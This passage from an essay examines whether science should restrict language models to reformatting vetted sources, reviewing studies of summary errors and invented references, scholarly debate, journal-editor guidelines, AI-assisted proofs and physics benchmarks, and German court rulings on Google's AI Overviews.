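Fifty-one summaries are too few for a firm estimate, and only one annotator scored them, so we can't tell whether another would have scored them similarly. An unsupported claim can also be true. Williams gives the example of a sentence explaining how a drug works, which is not in the trial record but which a patient might well find useful.

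Williams also automatically checked all 1,800 summaries, using a smaller model to estimate whether the source supports each sentence. The model's scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Adding ten related research abstracts to the prompt raised the share of sentences that passed the check by only 1.3 percentage points, and the check misses the most common fault.

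Other work has found a much lower error rate. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. If errors occurred independently, a twenty-sentence summary would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true chance lower, but a user who checks many summaries would still find some errors.

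### Would a person catch the remaining errors?

Users have to catch any remaining errors when they make the final comparison between the output and the source, and none of the three studies measured how well people do this. Users should be able to spot a silently reversed conclusion, because someone who has read a paper closely enough to vet it knows what it concludes. A researcher who pastes in hundreds of unread abstracts lacks this protection, but Mittelstadt and colleagues don't recommend doing that.

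Lost qualifiers are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing from a sentence that reads well and is roughly right. Comparing a summary with its source also takes longer for long documents, such as a forty-page report, which are the ones where a summary saves the most time.

Additions can escape notice too, as Maxim Topaz found when a chatbot added an invented reference to a text it was polishing. Polishing is about the purest case of translation a researcher will meet, since the researcher wrote the source, knows it well and wants only the wording changed. Unlike the two scientists behind the retracted *PNAS* commentary, Topaz had checked his references, but he still missed the invented one. Several layers of peer review missed it too, according to CBS News. Fortune (2026) reports that the journal's query reached him a few weeks after he had submitted the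 paper.

These accounts don't describe how he checked. If he only looked for references that seemed wrong, he would probably have missed the invented ones, because they tend to look right. Topaz told 林 that invented references name real, well-known researchers, fit the topic and have plausible dates. A check after one round of revision also can't catch a reference that the chatbot adds in the next.

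A simple program could have caught this error by comparing the reference lists before and after polishing and flagging any new entry, since correcting grammar should not change the list. The same method works for numbers, names and quotations. It would not have helped with the dulaglutide summary, because the model had reworded the whole conclusion and the program would have marked all of it as changed.

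Publishers are also turning to software. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. The *Lancet* journals already use automated screening, but Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for their research integrity, said that current tools cannot always recognise realistic AI-generated references, so editors still examine doubtful ones themselves. Human checking also missed errors before chatbots. Topaz pointed to earlier research that found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical papers.

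## Should science confine language models to translation?

The press covered the comment when it appeared, but few published works have responded to it by name. Most participants in the wider debate address the same question independently. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell themselves developed the argument furthest, in a 2024 paper on developers' legal duties that quotes the comment.

In Duboust's Euronews article, Mittelstadt called ChatGPT "a very unreliable research assistant" and said that he always fact-checks what it gives him. This is looser than the comment's rule, since it lets people ask for facts if they check them afterwards. If careful users can work that way, it isn't obvious why science should confine LLMs to translation.

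### Four groups of scientists disagree

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Binz, Alaniz and colleagues asked four groups of researchers for their views and had each group respond to the others.

Eric Schulz's group also compares LLMs to research assistants, but calls them "knowledgeable". The group sees no need for new rules, because people also make mistakes, plagiarise and fabricate, and existing rules already require scientists to check information whatever its source, cite properly and take responsibility for what they publish. GPT-4 wrote the first draft of the group's essay from meeting notes in September 2023, which would count as translation in the comment's sense if the notes contained the arguments. The comparison with an assistant is weak in one respect, because a popular model's flaws can affect thousands of laboratories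 at once rather than just one.

Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West would allow fewer uses of LLMs than the comment does. They accept LLMs for grammar checking, transcription and machine translation, which they take to include generating code, but they doubt that LLMs are the right tool for summarising papers. Extractive summarisers already do that by selecting passages from the source. A program that copies whole sentences can't drop a qualifier from the middle of one, as the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did. Bender's group also argues that people can't help making sense of fluent text and so judge it poorly. If so, the comment's final comparison between output and source is less dependable than it sounds.

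Bender's group objects more broadly that researchers organise and refine their ideas by writing, so a model that takes over the writing takes over some of the thinking. The group also argues that papers are messages between scientists, and that producing more of them is not the same as progress. It says that using an LLM for a first draft breaches the norms against plagiarism, because nobody can trace where the model's sentences came from. By that standard, the essay by Schulz's group in the same article breaches those norms. Yet Bender's group doesn't ask for new prohibitions either, since it thinks existing norms already rule out the bad uses.

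Marco Marelli and colleagues are mainly concerned with disclosure. They want authors to name the model, explain what they used it for and, where feasible, publish the prompts and responses. They argue that taking responsibility for a text isn't enough, because developers reveal too little about training data for any author to fully verify where generated text comes from. A published prompt would also show readers whether the author gave the model the facts. Marelli's group expects LLMs to help researchers who aren't native English speakers, but warns that checking a text may take as much time as the model saved in writing it.

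Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman make an argument that would still apply if models never made mistakes. They want people to keep control of what science studies, because that choice depends on values as well as data, and values change. Researchers no longer approach homosexuality as a disorder, for example, or study genetics through eugenics. Botvinick and Gershman also want human understanding to remain a core goal of basic science, so accurate predictions that nobody can explain would not be enough.

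Schulz's group replied that scientists should accept help from an AI system that had proved good at picking fruitful topics. But someone has to decide which topics were fruitful before the system can have a good record, and Botvinick and Gershman want humans to make that judgement.

### What journal editors will accept

An agreement among journal editors makes practical recommendations close to the comment's. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review, and editorial processes* (De Cassai, Dost and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds. The participants were 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals or their delegates. The editors would let authors use LLMs for limited tasks if the authors disclose the use and a person verifies all the output. They would not allow models to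 generate data, references, conclusions or whole manuscripts, or reviewers to use models to write their reports.

The editors' rule depends on what the model produces, whereas the comment's depends on what the user puts in. The editors' rule is easier to apply. In the case of the retracted *PNAS* commentary, turning PubMed identifiers into references may have seemed like mere formatting, but a ban on generated references would have made clear that it wasn't allowed. The editors' rule is also blunter, because it doesn't make clear whether an author may have a model restyle a reference whose full details are in the prompt.

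The study records what editors find acceptable but does not show which policies reduce errors. Of the 147 eligible journals, 92 did not reply to the invitation, and a statement could reach consensus even if up to 30% of voters did not rate it highly.

### Checking the result instead of restricting the task

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) makes the most developed case for relying on checks. Rathkopf, a philosopher at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, argues that generative models will never stop hallucinating entirely, but that scientists can still draw reliable conclusions from them if the whole workflow is reliable, including the steps that catch or allow for the model's errors.

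His first case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they interact with. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the model sometimes predicts a neat, compact one for them anyway. The developers reduced this fault by training the model on examples that show such stretches as loose loops. To deal with the remaining errors, the system generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking uses a part of the network trained to predict errors, a penalty for overlapping atoms, and a bonus for structures that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as shapeless stretches usually are. The user receives the top-ranked structure with a confidence score for each region. The team tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores did correspond to shapeless regions.

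Individual errors matter less in SEEDS, a weather model that takes a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512 in total. The developers admit they can't rule out forecasts that combine temperatures and pressures that could not physically occur together. But forecasters use the whole set to estimate probabilities, which the developers corrected for bias and tested against weather data they had held back. Impossible forecasts do little harm if they are rare and don't all err in the same direction.

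Neither system is an LLM, and both do much more than change the form of information that a user has checked. They show that a model can supply new content without misleading its users. Rathkopf concedes, however, that such workflows are possible only where scientists already know a lot about the subject. AlphaFold's checks depend on established knowledge of proteins, and a researcher who asks a chatbot about an obscure finding usually has nothing comparable.

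The comment's method is a workflow in Rathkopf's sense. The vetted source provides the independent knowledge, and the user catches errors by comparing the output with that source. On this reading, the dispute is about whether other checks can also catch errors, and in mathematics one of them catches errors better than the user's comparison does.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which researchers had based many other results in computer science. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying them all can take 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis said that no method could avoid exponential growth, so that the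 time needed would always be at least about 2 to the power cn for some fixed c above zero. According to Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, the running time of the model's algorithm is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

The square root in the denominator grows without limit, though very slowly, so for large enough n the exponent falls below any fixed multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis.

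The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

This was not translation, because no vetted source contained the algorithm. Mathematicians who followed the comment's advice strictly would not have asked the model for it. The case therefore counts against restricting models to translation, but it does not weaken the comment's warning about misplaced trust, because people can accept the answer without trusting the model. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so a person must still check that this statement means what the announcement says.

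The result also goes against a prediction by Bender's group that small, specialised models would beat LLMs at most of the work people and machines do together in science. AlphaFold fits that prediction, but general-purpose models have done far better in mathematics and theoretical physics than the group expected.

### Calculations without a proof checker

Theoretical physics is a harder case for both sides. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. One asks for a quantity from black hole physics in a four-dimensional spacetime. An expert would find an earlier paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. This took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day.

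With web access and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, for an average of under $3 each. The team first marked several of its correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. This supports Schulz's point that people are fallible too, and it means an expert's answer is not a perfect check either.

The team also ran the test without web access, and GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that these models have memorised large parts of the literature. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn against using a model's memory this way, but here it worked at least 92% of the time. It worked less well for the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved only 50% of the problems without the web and 54% with it.

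Mittelstadt and colleagues could reply that the physicists knew what answer to expect. A researcher with a new problem does not, and would have to do the calculation another way to find out whether it is the one in fifty that the model gets wrong. Checking is harder in medicine, where no program can establish whether a drug works and a clinical trial takes years. To check what a model says about existing trials, a doctor would in practice have to open the papers, which are the sources Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend starting with.

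This reply is persuasive for facts but much less so for ideas. A trial tests a hypothesis the same way whether a person or a model proposed it, so a bad hypothesis may waste money but needn't enter the literature as a finding. Limiting LLMs to translation would exclude their hypotheses along with their unsupported factual claims.

### Correct answers and understanding

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell close by asking what we want to automate, a question that accuracy figures cannot settle. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it. Tao has been optimistic about AI, and Binz and colleagues quote his 2023 prediction that AI of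 about 2026, combined with proof checkers and search, would be "a trustworthy co-author".

The mathematicians' position resembles Botvinick and Gershman's, but it doesn't lead to the comment's rule. Researchers can lose understanding through translation too, if they have a model write up bullet points they would otherwise have had to think through. A machine's proof can add to understanding if people study it, and the simpler proofs that followed the refutation suggest that some did. Chandra and colleagues divide the work between people and models differently. Their benchmark tests only what comes after a physicist has constructed theories, asked the right questions of them and turned those questions into calculations. They think those earlier steps still need human experts, though they say this could change in the near future.

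### From advice to a legal duty

All these proposals leave the work of preventing errors mainly to researchers and journals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) shifted some of that work to the companies in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They define careless speech as output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit". Unlike a liar, who deliberately distorts the truth, Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect.

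Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell see the harm as cumulative. Each small error may matter little, but over time many of them could degrade what people know and make it more uniform. Such harm is hard to measure or to trace to any one answer.

Wachter and colleagues accept that developers can voluntarily improve accuracy through measures such as better-curated data, expert feedback and audits. They consider these insufficient on their own because truth competes with other goals, such as profit, and because most technical fixes come after the model has already learned from unchecked text. They also find disclaimers inadequate. For example, Microsoft advertised its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant", while a notice told users to double-check the facts.

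Language models have since done better on tests of factual recall, and no legal duty to tell the truth caused the improvement. This weakens the argument somewhat, but such tests don't measure whether answers are slanted or oversimplified.

Their proposed duty would require providers of general-purpose LLMs to minimise careless speech, align their models with ground truth and draw on a wider, more representative range of sources, all through open, democratic processes. Relying on such processes is slightly at odds with the comment, which criticised LLMs for a consensus-based approach to truth. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell could answer that public deliberation is better than counting how often a phrase appears online, but someone would still have to decide what counts as true on disputed questions.

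Wachter and colleagues found little in European law to build on, because existing duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. One of the laws they considered was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. It never came into force, and the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

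They saw more promise in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested words such as "fraud" after a businessman's name. The court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions because its own program had produced them. But it said Google would normally have to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a German publishing house an interim injunction over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the overview answered yes, described subscription traps and connected the publisher to other companies. The court found that the web pages linked as the overview's sources did not support this connection (LG München I, 2026). The injunction covers most of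 the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. This defence is close to the comment's own advice, which leaves the final comparison with the sources to the user. The court in effect gave that task to the provider. It said that the chance to check a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability, that the overview gave readers no reason to check, and that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. Google, however, could have compared the text with its source pages, and had failed to do so even after the publisher complained.

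Other German courts have not all agreed. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich decision as converging with rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker, in its commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin view closer to European law's traditional distinction between providing content and passing it on. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other.

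Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Hamm court has also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could bring the question before the judges best placed to settle it.

Even a final victory for the publisher would establish much less than the duty that Wachter and colleagues want. The publisher could sue because the overview made false claims about its business, but no one could have brought the same case over the misleading dulaglutide summary, because it damaged nobody's reputation.
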